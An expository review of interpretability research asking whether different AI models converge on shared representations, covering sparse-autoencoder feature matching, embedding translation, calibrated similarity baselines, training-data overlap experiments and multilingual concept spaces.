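The individual neurons of a language model are hard to compare, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers get around this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of simpler features. It takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'h$$

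where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $h$ has many more entries than $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ to be close to $x$ while keeping nearly all entries of $h$ at zero. Each entry of $h$ is a feature, and it tends to become active for one kind of input, such as words about anger. The matching column of $W'$ gives that feature's direction in the model's space.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to compare pairs of language models. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with it. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept a pair only if the five tokens that most activated each feature had at least one word in common.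 For the main results, they also removed cases where several features shared one partner. They then tested whether the paired features had similar positions relative to one another in the two models.

In the middle layers, the arrangement of paired features was much more similar than that of randomly paired ones. The same was true of groups of features with related meanings, such as emotions. But Lan and colleagues report that filtering out the punctuation pairs raised the scores significantly. They also did not expect every feature to have a counterpart, and their scores cover only the features that could be matched.

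The models were also closely related. The method needs two models with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and in each of the four main comparisons both models came from the same family. One compared Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, which had been trained on the same documents in the same order. Another compared the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, both of which Google had distilled from a larger model. The other two compared Gemma 1 with Gemma 2 and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Similar features in such closely related models show that the features persist across a change of size or version, which is universality only in the weakest of the three senses.

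### Translation without a dictionary

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a single vector, usually so that a search engine can find similar passages. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by trying to convert one model's vectors into those another model would have produced, without seeing the two models' vectors for the same text.

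Vec2vec trains a network to translate vectors from each model into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space. The training has no matched examples, so it relies on three indirect signals. First, a separate network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. Second, a vector translated to the other space and back should return to where it started. Third, passages that were close together before translation should still be close together afterwards.

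vec2vec can work only if the two models' clouds of vectors have similar shapes, just as two maps of one coastline could be matched without place names. For the best pairs of models, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. In some cases vec2vec matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without an error. Matches this good are very unlikely to be an artefact of how the vectors were compared, and they are some of the strongest evidence that embedding models share a structure.

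The success of Jha and colleagues in translating between embedding models is much weaker evidence about the source of the models' shared structure than about its existence. Two of the models, E5 and GTE, started from the weights of BERT, which Google had trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of English books. A third, GTR, started from T5, which had been trained on English pages from Common Crawl. The passages used to train the translator also came from Wikipedia. A shared English-language culture would give the models' embeddings a similar structure, just as a shared world would. Translating between an embedding model trained only on Japanese and one trained only on English would be a better test.

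### One set of features for several models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) learned a common set of features from the start, whereas earlier work matched features after the fact. It trained one sparse autoencoder for four models with roughly a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one dictionary of features. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders for each model.

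A dictionary that works well for all four models would not by itself show that they use the same features, since a large dictionary could hold some features for Qwen and others for Llama. Ognev and colleagues therefore identified the 128 most active features for the same token in each model separately. On average, 59 of these were the same in all four models. The strength of a typical shared feature was also correlated across models, at 0.785, or 1.8 times the figure for separately trained autoencoders matched afterwards.

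Part of this agreement comes from the training method. Training rewarded the autoencoder for reconstructing one model's activations from another's features, which favoured features the models had in common. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this, and their best answer is to add new models later with the dictionary frozen. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different company, then did about as well as with its own autoencoder. The models still did not use the features in quite the same way. Scores for how well each feature affected a model's output correlated at only 0.48 between models.

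OLMo-2 was trained mostly on Common Crawl, but the developers of the other three models have not published enough about their training data to calculate any overlap. The dictionary was built entirely from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages that Hugging Face filtered out of Common Crawl for their educational value. Features that the four models share on these pages might not cover what they do with Hindi or Arabic text. Ognev and colleagues did little testing in other languages, and they claim only that a shared dictionary is possible for the models they tried.

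Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a similar shared space for Llama-3.2, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo-2. Given one model's vector for a passage, they could pick out another model's vector for the same passage more than 99% of the time when the text was like that in the training set. This fell to between 61% and 79% on independent texts covering nine topics and behaviours, such as mathematics, refusals and emotion.

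However, these five models had already passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues first fitted a simple linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2 and checked how often the map found the right match among 4,096 options. They kept a model only if its map succeeded more than half the time. The success rate was at least 90% for every model they kept and at most 5% for every model they rejected. This is a reasonable way to choose models for a practical tool, but it means that agreement among the selected models cannot show how common such agreement is in general.

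The rejected models deserve more attention than they have received. If a shared world or shared web text were enough to align any two language models' representations, no candidate should have failed so badly. But a few abnormally large activations or a poor choice of layer might explain the failures, in which case the models' representations could still have a similar structure.

### What better baselines remove

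A similarity score means little unless we know what score two unrelated sets of vectors would get. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues measure this by keeping the first model's vectors in order and shuffling the second's, so that one model's vector for a dog might be compared with the other's vector for a bridge. The resulting score, the shuffled baseline, can't come from the two models representing the same thing in similar ways.

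The CKA score that unrelated representations get by chance grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors and $n$ is the number of test inputs. Wider models therefore get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. In Huh and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, $d/n$ went as high as 8. The chance score for overlap among $k$ nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, regardless of the models' width. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck.

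Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole procedure many times on shuffled inputs, including the search for the best layers. They take the score $\tau$ that shuffled inputs exceed only about 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

For instance, a CKA of 0.50 would fall to 0.17 if shuffled inputs often reached 0.40, while a nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would only fall to 0.14.

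Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after. For a distance based on the Procrustes rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for a measure based on nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They did not test pairs of language models, so the result applies to such pairs only by analogy.

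However, the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. For a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with capability after calibration. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, agreement weakened at both scales. They concluded that models converge on which items belong together, locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

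*From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, argues that such disputes arise largely because each side uses a different criterion for agreement. It found that nearly 90% of the tree links shared by two models connected an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one.

The reply also reran the calibration on four families of language models. For each family, it measured how closely CKA with vision models followed the size of the language model, on a scale from −1 to 1:

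| Family | Size trend before calibration | Size trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in three families but did not change it in Pythia. The reply attributes the difference to the search for the best layers. The layer with the highest shuffled baseline sets the threshold for the whole model, and in some families that threshold grows faster than the real score. At a fixed layer, with Huh and colleagues' way of preparing the vectors, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. But with a different standard way of scaling the vectors, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth turned negative for both CKA and nearest neighbours. LLaMA and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

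One measurement in the reply bears more directly on shared data. As the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, an item's ten nearest neighbours became more similar to it, so models had to agree on finer details to score well. The typical score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for pairs of a language model and a vision model, fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly fell at all for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting values. Agreement about fine details therefore held up better between models with more in common. But the pairs differ in kind of input as well as in training data, so this ordering can't show which matters more.

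Comparison with untrained networks controls for the similarity that comes from architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (May 2026), untrained models had a higher mean CKA than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612) and a higher overlap of nearest neighbours (0.592 against 0.435). But the trained models' CKA varied widely between layers. It reached 0.944 in the middle layers, above the average for untrained models, and fell to 0.274 in the layers after a model had settled on an answer.

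*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* found a different pattern when it compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5. CKA was again far higher without training, at about 0.81 compared with 0.01 after training, but the neighbour score was three to six times higher with training. The paper attributes this pattern to a few very large activations, which dominate CKA in trained models but have much less effect on a ranking of neighbours. This was a single pair of models, and a low CKA between trained models may reflect those few activations more than what the models learned.

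None of these baselines removes the effect of shared training data. Shuffling stops matching one model's "wedding" with the other's, which breaks any agreement about weddings that both models learned from the same English writers. That agreement therefore counts as real similarity above the baseline. An untrained network has learned nothing from English writers, so comparing against one doesn't remove their influence either. The similarity that remains after both corrections reflects something both models learned, which could have come from the world or from the people who wrote the text.

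A small experiment in the same paper hints at what some of it might be, but the evidence is weak. The experiment used only 12 pairs of associated words and 12 pairs of synonyms, and tested whether each model placed the paired words closer together than expected by chance. Qwen2 and Mistral-7B did so for associated words at every layer tested, but only Mistral-7B did so reliably for synonyms. For the other three models, the paper concludes that the grouping seems to reflect which topics occur together in the training text more than a grasp of meaning.

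### Why many agreeing models are not many witnesses

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of some 350 peoples to the Anthropological Institute. He had counted how often customs of marriage and descent occurred together, and took the patterns as evidence of general laws of social development. At the meeting, Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If neighbouring peoples had copied a custom from each other or inherited it from common ancestors, Tylor would have counted one case many times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

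Shared training data could also explain agreement among publicly released models. They have Common Crawl, Wikipedia and BERT as common sources, and some are trained on text that others generated.

In the wedding example, sampling noise shifts each model's value for "wedding" and "red" by about 0.2. Averaging twenty models, each trained on a separate million windows of the 90% mix, would reduce the noise to about 0.04. But the average would still be 1.06 below the value for an even mix, and training another twenty models on the same mix would not bring it closer.

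A standard formula from statistics shows how much the extra models are worth. Suppose the results of $N$ models have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two have the correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1 + (N-1)r\bigr]$$

If the models were independent, it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The correlated models are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

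$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

With 20 models and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 20/16.2, or about 1.2. The 0.8 is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real value.

| Correlation $r$ | Effective number, 20 models | Effective number, 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of models never exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between models, however many there are. Lowering the correlation therefore helps far more than adding models. Five independent models would provide more evidence than a hundred with a correlation of 0.2.

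The correlation $r$ in this formula describes how far the models' errors have a common source, not how similar their representations are, which is what a score such as CKA measures. Models could have perfectly similar representations and independent errors if each had separately learned the same representation from the world. Their similarity could be just as high with almost entirely shared errors if they had all learned the same custom from the same writers. Researchers therefore can't work out $r$ from the agreement itself, and need models whose training data differ in known ways.

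Counting pairs of models makes the evidence look larger still. The 14 core models in *Convergence Without Understanding* form 91 pairs, but each model appears in 13 of them. Four of the 14 are versions of Qwen-2.5, and three are versions of Gemma. The 204 pairs in Gröger and colleagues' study come from 17 vision models and only 12 language models. Those 12 belong to three families, including LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, which was trained on a reconstruction of LLaMA's data. The formula assumes the same correlation for every pair, so it does not exactly fit sets that mix close and distant relations, but the closely related models add the least evidence.

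Anthropologists dealt with Galton's problem partly by choosing their cases more carefully. In 1969, George Murdock and Douglas White selected 186 societies, each from a different cultural area and with as little recent contact with the others as possible. A comparable list of language models would include one trained on the writing of each group that has had little contact with the rest. Developers have released few such models, so researchers who want to vary the shared data usually have to train their own.

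## Experiments that vary how many documents two models share

Li, Vu, Awofisayo and Wenger (2025) trained pairs of small models from scratch and varied how much training data each pair shared. Within each experiment, they kept the architecture, task and amount of data the same, so only the overlap changed. They extended the work to larger models in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 conference paper.

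### Splitting one collection between two models

For the image classifiers, Li, Vu and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs sorted into 10 and 100 categories, and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories. They also trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. The language models were small transformers trained on either Shakespeare or TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that OpenAI's models wrote.

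For text, Li, Vu and colleagues cut a corpus into 80 equal blocks and randomly assigned blocks to the two models in each pair. For images, both classifiers in a pair learned the same categories, but from partly or wholly different pictures. The overlap ranged from 0 (no shared training examples) to 1 (all shared). They trained ten pairs of models with different random seeds for each image collection and six for each text collection.

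Li, Vu and colleagues then measured CKA on test data from the training collection and on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and the unfamiliar text included WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the straight lines they fitted to the scores. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that each line accounts for.

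| Trained on | Tested on | CKA at zero overlap | Rise from zero to full overlap | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | handwritten digits | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| TinyImageNet | house numbers | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TinyImageNet | handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
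| Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Shakespeare | TinyStories | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Shakespeare | WikiText | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (autoencoder) | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Models that shared more data were more alike in every row except the last, which shows the autoencoder. Li, Vu and colleagues suspect that it was too small to learn rich representations. Its score was also already 0.99 at zero overlap, so it could hardly rise.

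### The slope and what remains at zero

Each row of the table describes a line

$$s(\alpha) = s_0 + b\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the overlap, $s_0$ is the similarity at zero overlap and $b$ is the slope. The slope shows whether sharing documents makes models more alike, and in these experiments it does. But $s_0$ is much the larger number. Two CIFAR-100 classifiers with no pictures in common had 79% of the similarity of two classifiers with identical training data (0.45 out of 0.57). For the Shakespeare models tested on Shakespeare, the figure was 92%.

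Document overlap explains only a modest part of the agreement in these experiments. If models agreed mainly because they had memorised the same documents, the slope would be steep and $s_0$ would be close to the score of unrelated models, but the results did not show this pattern. One would expect a flat line with a high $s_0$ whether both models had learned about the same world or from the same culture.

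The wedding example shows why. Suppose each of two models sees a million windows of the 90% mix and learns nothing but the PMI of "wedding" and "red". Sampling noise gives each model's value a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.23. If the models share a fraction $\alpha$ of their windows, the standard deviation of the gap between their values is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}$$

which is about 0.3 at zero overlap, 0.2 at half overlap and 0 at full overlap. With a hundred million windows each, the gap at zero overlap is only about 0.03. The slope, which in this example measures only sampling noise, has almost disappeared, but the bias of the mix remains.

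By the same reasoning, document overlap should matter less as training sets from a single source grow. The TinyStories results are consistent with this. The corpus was far larger and more uniform than Shakespeare's works, and the models' CKA on TinyStories stayed at about 0.97 at every level of overlap. In the 2026 paper, which includes large language models, the evidence that overlap raises similarity is clear for classification, but the trends are weaker for language generation. Neither result proves the point, since the models and corpora also differ in other ways.

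The size of $s_0$ also depends on the similarity measure. On TinyStories, the Shakespeare models had a CKA of about 0.8 but a mutual nearest-neighbour score of only around 0.1 to 0.15. For classifiers, the two measures differ on which models are most alike. The CIFAR-10 pairs had a CKA above 0.9 and a neighbour score below about 0.1, whereas the CIFAR-100 pairs had a CKA of around 0.5 and a neighbour score above 0.2. A likely reason is that a CIFAR-10 classifier gathers its images into ten tight clusters. Two such classifiers form similar clusters, which dominate CKA, but there is little reason to expect a given frog image to have the same nearest neighbour among a thousand other frogs in both.

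### Zero overlap is not independence

At zero overlap, the two Shakespeare models were trained on different lines by the same playwright. Because the blocks were assigned at random, one model may have been trained on the start of a scene and the other on its end. Both training sets contain the same kings, insults and iambic verse. The two TinyStories models were trained on different stories from the same generators, in the same simple English. The CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained on different photographs, but the same people chose the 100 categories and decided which pictures belonged in each.

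So $s_0$ includes the effects of everything the two halves share: the world they describe, the language, the style, the culture and the data collection method. It also includes the effect of the architecture. Li, Vu and colleagues report nearly the same scores with a version of CKA that corrects for the width of the vectors, so chance agreement between wide vectors can't account for $s_0$. But that correction doesn't remove the similarity between two untrained networks of the same design. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that this similarity was high, so a score of 0.80 is hard to interpret without the score for untrained copies of these models.

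Identifiability theory gives one reason to expect high similarity without shared documents. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi (2024) explain in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* that many common kinds of model must have the same representation up to a linear map if they assign equal likelihood to the data and the data are diverse enough. Two random halves of a corpus have nearly the same statistics, so models fitted to them should assign nearly equal likelihoods. This explanation is only partial, because real models rarely have exactly equal likelihoods, as Nielsen and colleagues point out, and a match up to a linear map doesn't guarantee a high CKA. As with the other convergence proofs, the argument also applies to two halves of a misleading corpus.

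A better test would change the source of the text as well as the documents. Li, Vu and colleagues came closer to this in another experiment, where they trained each language model on up to three whole corpora and varied how many the two models shared. The corpora included Shakespeare, TinyStories, WikiText, and collections of computer code, web text and textbook passages. On text from corpora that neither model had seen, the fitted CKA was 0.58 when the models shared no corpora and 0.42 higher when they shared all of them. By comparison, two models that had read separate halves of Shakespeare scored 0.78 on WikiText, and the score rose by only 0.07 as the overlap increased.

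Models were much less alike when their documents came from different sources than when they came from different parts of one source, and this result bears most directly on the rival explanation. The comparison is rough, though, because the test texts were not the same and the lines fit the data loosely. The line for text that only one of the two models had seen reaches 1.03 at full overlap, which is above CKA's maximum of 1. The corpora also differed in subject, not just style, so a model trained on code and a model trained on fairy tales had learned about different parts of the world. All the text was in English or programming languages, so even the 0.58 comes from models with a great deal in common.

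### The same pictures with different labels

Li, Vu and colleagues also held the pictures constant and changed what the models had to do with them. For this they made ColorShapeDigit800K, a set of images that each have one of eight shapes, one of ten digits and one of ten colours. Both classifiers in a pair trained on identical images, but the labels differed:

| Overlap in task | What the two classifiers learned to name | CKA on the fitted line |
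|---|---|---|
| none | shape / digit | 0.01 |
| partial | two attributes each, one of them in common, such as shape and digit / shape and colour | 0.33 |
| complete | shape, digit and colour / shape, digit and colour | 0.65 |

Two networks trained on the same images had almost no similarity when one learned shapes and the other digits. Sharing data, and the world it depicts, was clearly not enough to make them agree. Each network kept the information its labels required, and because an image's shape gives no clue to its digit, the two representations were unrelated. On images unlike those in training, similarity also rose with the overlap between tasks, though even classifiers whose labels had nothing in common had some similarity, about 0.2 for house numbers.

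The labels in this experiment play the role that people's ways of sorting things play in text. For example, people can label the same dogs by ancestry or by their place in the household. Nearly all language models are trained to predict the next token, but two corpora written by people who sort things differently could still set somewhat different tasks, because the text determines what the next token is. However, a language model has to predict very many things at once, as Huh and colleagues stress, and few of them are as easy to separate as shapes and digits.

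A further experiment changed data and task together by training the two classifiers on different sets of categories from CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet and varying how many they shared. Similarity mostly rose with the overlap, but on CIFAR-100's own test images it fell from 0.76 to 0.65 along the fitted line, and on TinyImageNet's it hardly changed. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the fall to the features spreading over a wider area when the models shared more categories, as shown in a plot. But uniform stretching doesn't change CKA, so a wider spread can't be the whole reason. The test images came from the categories that both models had learned, so a higher overlap also added categories to the test, and high similarity may be easier to reach with fewer categories.

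To compare the experiments, Li, Vu and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the overlap $X$ and the CKA score $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}\right]$$

This is the average PMI over all combinations of overlap and score. It is zero if knowing the overlap does not help predict the score. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 for both together.

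These numbers don't show that task matters one and a half times as much as data. Mutual information measures how predictable the score is, so even a tiny rise in the score can give high mutual information if it is very regular. The maximum also depends on how many levels of overlap the experiment used. The value for task comes only from image classifiers trained on one artificial dataset, while the value for data averages over classifiers, autoencoders and language models. The autoencoders, whose scores barely changed, lower that average.

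The models were also very small. The language models could read only 256 tokens at a time, and Li, Vu and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about commercial systems from them. The two models in each pair also always had the same architecture. The 2026 paper partly addresses the concern about size, and it reports a positive association between overlap and similarity in many of its settings, but not all.

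### Vision models trained on different photographs

Larger vision models offer a less controlled version of the same comparison, because developers have trained them on many different image collections. The question of whether different representations capture the same information goes back at least to Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places, the forerunner of Places-365. The two networks differed in both photographs and task, since ImageNet's labels name objects and those of Places name scenes. The joined network worked, which is good evidence that some visual structure, especially in the early layers, survives a change of both. But the layer that joined the networks was trained too, so it could make up for some of the differences between them. The result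 therefore shows that the two representations are compatible, which is a weaker finding than that they arrange images in the same way.

Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of test images. They calculated the CKA of every pair of models on each set, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The training objective affected this consistency most, while architecture and size did not seem to matter much. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less consistent among supervised classifiers and models trained to match images with captions.

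This agrees with the experiment on shapes and digits, but it is weaker evidence about training data than it may appear. The 23 datasets in the study were test images. Ciernik and colleagues left out models trained on specialised or synthetic images, so all 64 had learned from large and varied collections. Because the training data varied so little in this respect, the study couldn't show much of an effect from it. They also note that the properties of the models often go together. A model that matches images with captions usually learned from captioned pictures on the web, so part of the apparent effect of its objective could come from its data. These caption-trained models were more similar to one another than the models in any other group were.

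Training data matters more when researchers include a wider range of training images. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) measured how well 224 vision models predict activity in the human visual system, and compared models that differed in only one respect. Changing the training images had the largest and most consistent effect, while changing the architecture or the objective made little difference. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, likewise found that the type of image affected the models' similarity to the brain independently of model size and amount of training.

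The two kinds of study measure different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Conwell and colleagues found that many models predicted brain activity about equally well even though their representations clearly differed. None of these studies measures how much the similarity between large vision models changes with the amount of training data they share. Measuring that would require training large models with the same objective on image collections that differ by known amounts, and separating the effect of different pictures from the effect of different people choosing what to photograph.

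## Experiments that vary the languages in the training mix

Meta trained its Llama 2 models on text that was almost 90% English. German made up 0.17% of the text and Chinese 0.13%, yet the models can translate French into Chinese. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether they do this by way of English. If so, two models trained mostly on English could represent Chinese or Finnish text similarly because both had turned it into something like English.

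### English words in the middle layers

A transformer passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token $t$:

$$P(t \mid h) \propto e^{(Uh)_t}$$

The vectors have the same dimension in every layer, so researchers can also apply $U$ to a vector from a middle layer. This method, called the logit lens, roughly shows what the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

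Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", without a translation. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word for "flower" nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only towards the end. The pattern was the same in all three sizes of the model, and when the task was to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

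Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that is partly separate from the words of any language but lies closer to English than to the others. This is a weaker claim than that the model translates everything into English first. The logit lens alone can't distinguish between the two, because it can only return tokens. A vector that represented flowers in no particular language would still be decoded as some word, and in a model trained mostly on English that word would probably be English.

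Later work supports the weaker account. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens with a method that ignores the vocabulary. This method treats a model's recorded vectors for text in each language as a cloud, then checks which cloud a new vector falls into. On the same vectors, the logit lens gave English much more weight than this method did, especially in the layers just past the middle. English alternatives also kept a fairly high probability in Llama 2, but a lower one in Aya-23 and a still lower one in Apertus. Aya-23 and Apertus both have stronger multilingual abilities than Llama 2.

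However, the English signal also appears without the logit lens, so it is not just an artefact of that method. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) used both the logit lens and patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Both methods pointed to a default towards English and the Latin script in the middle layers, before the target language appeared. When the target was Norwegian Nynorsk, the logit lens gave common English function words a probability of 0.01 in layer 16, 0.47 in layer 22 and 0.03 by layer 33. But these prompts went from English into the target language, so some of the English may have come from the prompt.

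*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) examined individual features in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. The features shared by at least nine languages were mostly in the early to middle layers, and the 540 features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. This fits a model that brings languages together, then separates them before producing output. English-heavy models therefore seem to have a partly shared representation that decodes most easily to English.

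### A mix without English

To find out whether the shared part depends on English, researchers have to change the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20% to 90%. They built the tokenizer from equal amounts of all five languages so it would not favour English.

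A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing a layer's activations it predicts what that layer and later ones will compute. For each feature $f$, Harrasse and colleagues counted the text sequences in each language that activated it. With $p_l(f)$ for the share of language $l$ in that count, they calculated the entropy

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\ln p_l(f)$$

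and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally to French and German scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1. The average was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, whatever the share of English.

They then trained a GPT-2 on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. The entropy rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle region therefore does not require any English in the training data. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of English from 0% to 100% in larger models, but measured only loss and benchmark scores.

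Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. Depth seems to matter, since a four-layer model did not show the rise and fall. But one mix without English can't show that the data are irrelevant. Web pages in French, German, Arabic and Chinese all contain some of the same numbers, brand names and web addresses, which a model could use to link the languages.

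### Translated text

Translations are a more obvious way for a model to learn that two languages express the same things. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested how much translations matter by training four 1.4-billion-parameter models. The text was 80% English and 20% Finnish, two unrelated languages. English–Finnish sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the 200 billion training tokens.

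They compared the models' vectors for translated sentences using a correlation that ignores any linear transformation between the two languages. The correlation peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above the scores for an untrained model and for shuffled pairs. The number of neurons that hardly distinguished English from Finnish was nearly constant across the models, at about 51,000 out of 132,000. Training on translated sentence pairs seemed to speed up the sharing early on, and the model trained without them had somewhat more neurons specific to one language. But overall alignment was about the same by the end of training.

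A model can evidently align two languages without seeing sentences next to their translations, but the model trained without sentence pairs still saw some translated text. Leino and Tiedemann took 5% of every model's text from the translation datasets to keep the subject matter similar. They also point out that the ordinary web text may contain hidden translations. Finnish and English web pages also cover many of the same films, products and news stories, and all four models were trained on this shared content.

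Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, followed the 1.7-billion-parameter version of EuroLLM, an open model for mainly European languages, through 26 checkpoints saved during its training. They recorded the vectors for a word such as the Spanish "molino" (mill) as the model translated it, and averaged them with the vectors for the same concept in other language pairs. They then had the model translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, but replaced its vectors for that word with the average for "mill". If the model answered "moulin", French for "mill", the average must have carried the concept in a form the model could use to produce French.

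The experiment used 256 pairs of concepts. For most pairs of languages, the model produced the inserted concept about as accurately as in normal translation, or more accurately. The effect appeared early in training. The model's wrong answers were more often related words, such as "dress" for "skirt", than unrelated ones. When the output was English, the model failed more often on concepts whose English words are rare, so how well a concept carried over depended partly on how often people write about it.

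Körner and colleagues also tried inserting vectors from a prompt that only copied English words. If every concept had to pass through English, these vectors should have worked best. They did at first for English output, but for Chinese and Russian output, vectors averaged over non-English languages worked at least as well. This is good evidence against a required English stage, but weaker evidence against a bias towards English, because averaging over many language pairs removes noise that the vectors from the English prompt still contained.

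For the first 90% of training, English made up half of EuroLLM's data, and most of the translations in that data were to or from English. In the final 10%, the English share fell to 32.5% and the translations paired many languages with each other. Word translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. But the developers raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, which could also explain the improvement. The shared space formed while translations to or from English were in the mix, so we can't tell from EuroLLM whether the space would have formed without them.

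### Shared parameters and shared content

A multilingual model has one set of parameters for all its languages. Storing every concept separately for each language would use up capacity it needs for other things, so training tends to favour reuse. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that limited capacity is one reason their models aligned English and Finnish without sentence pairs. Sharing saves space within one network, but this doesn't guarantee that two networks with separate parameters would arrive at the same representation.

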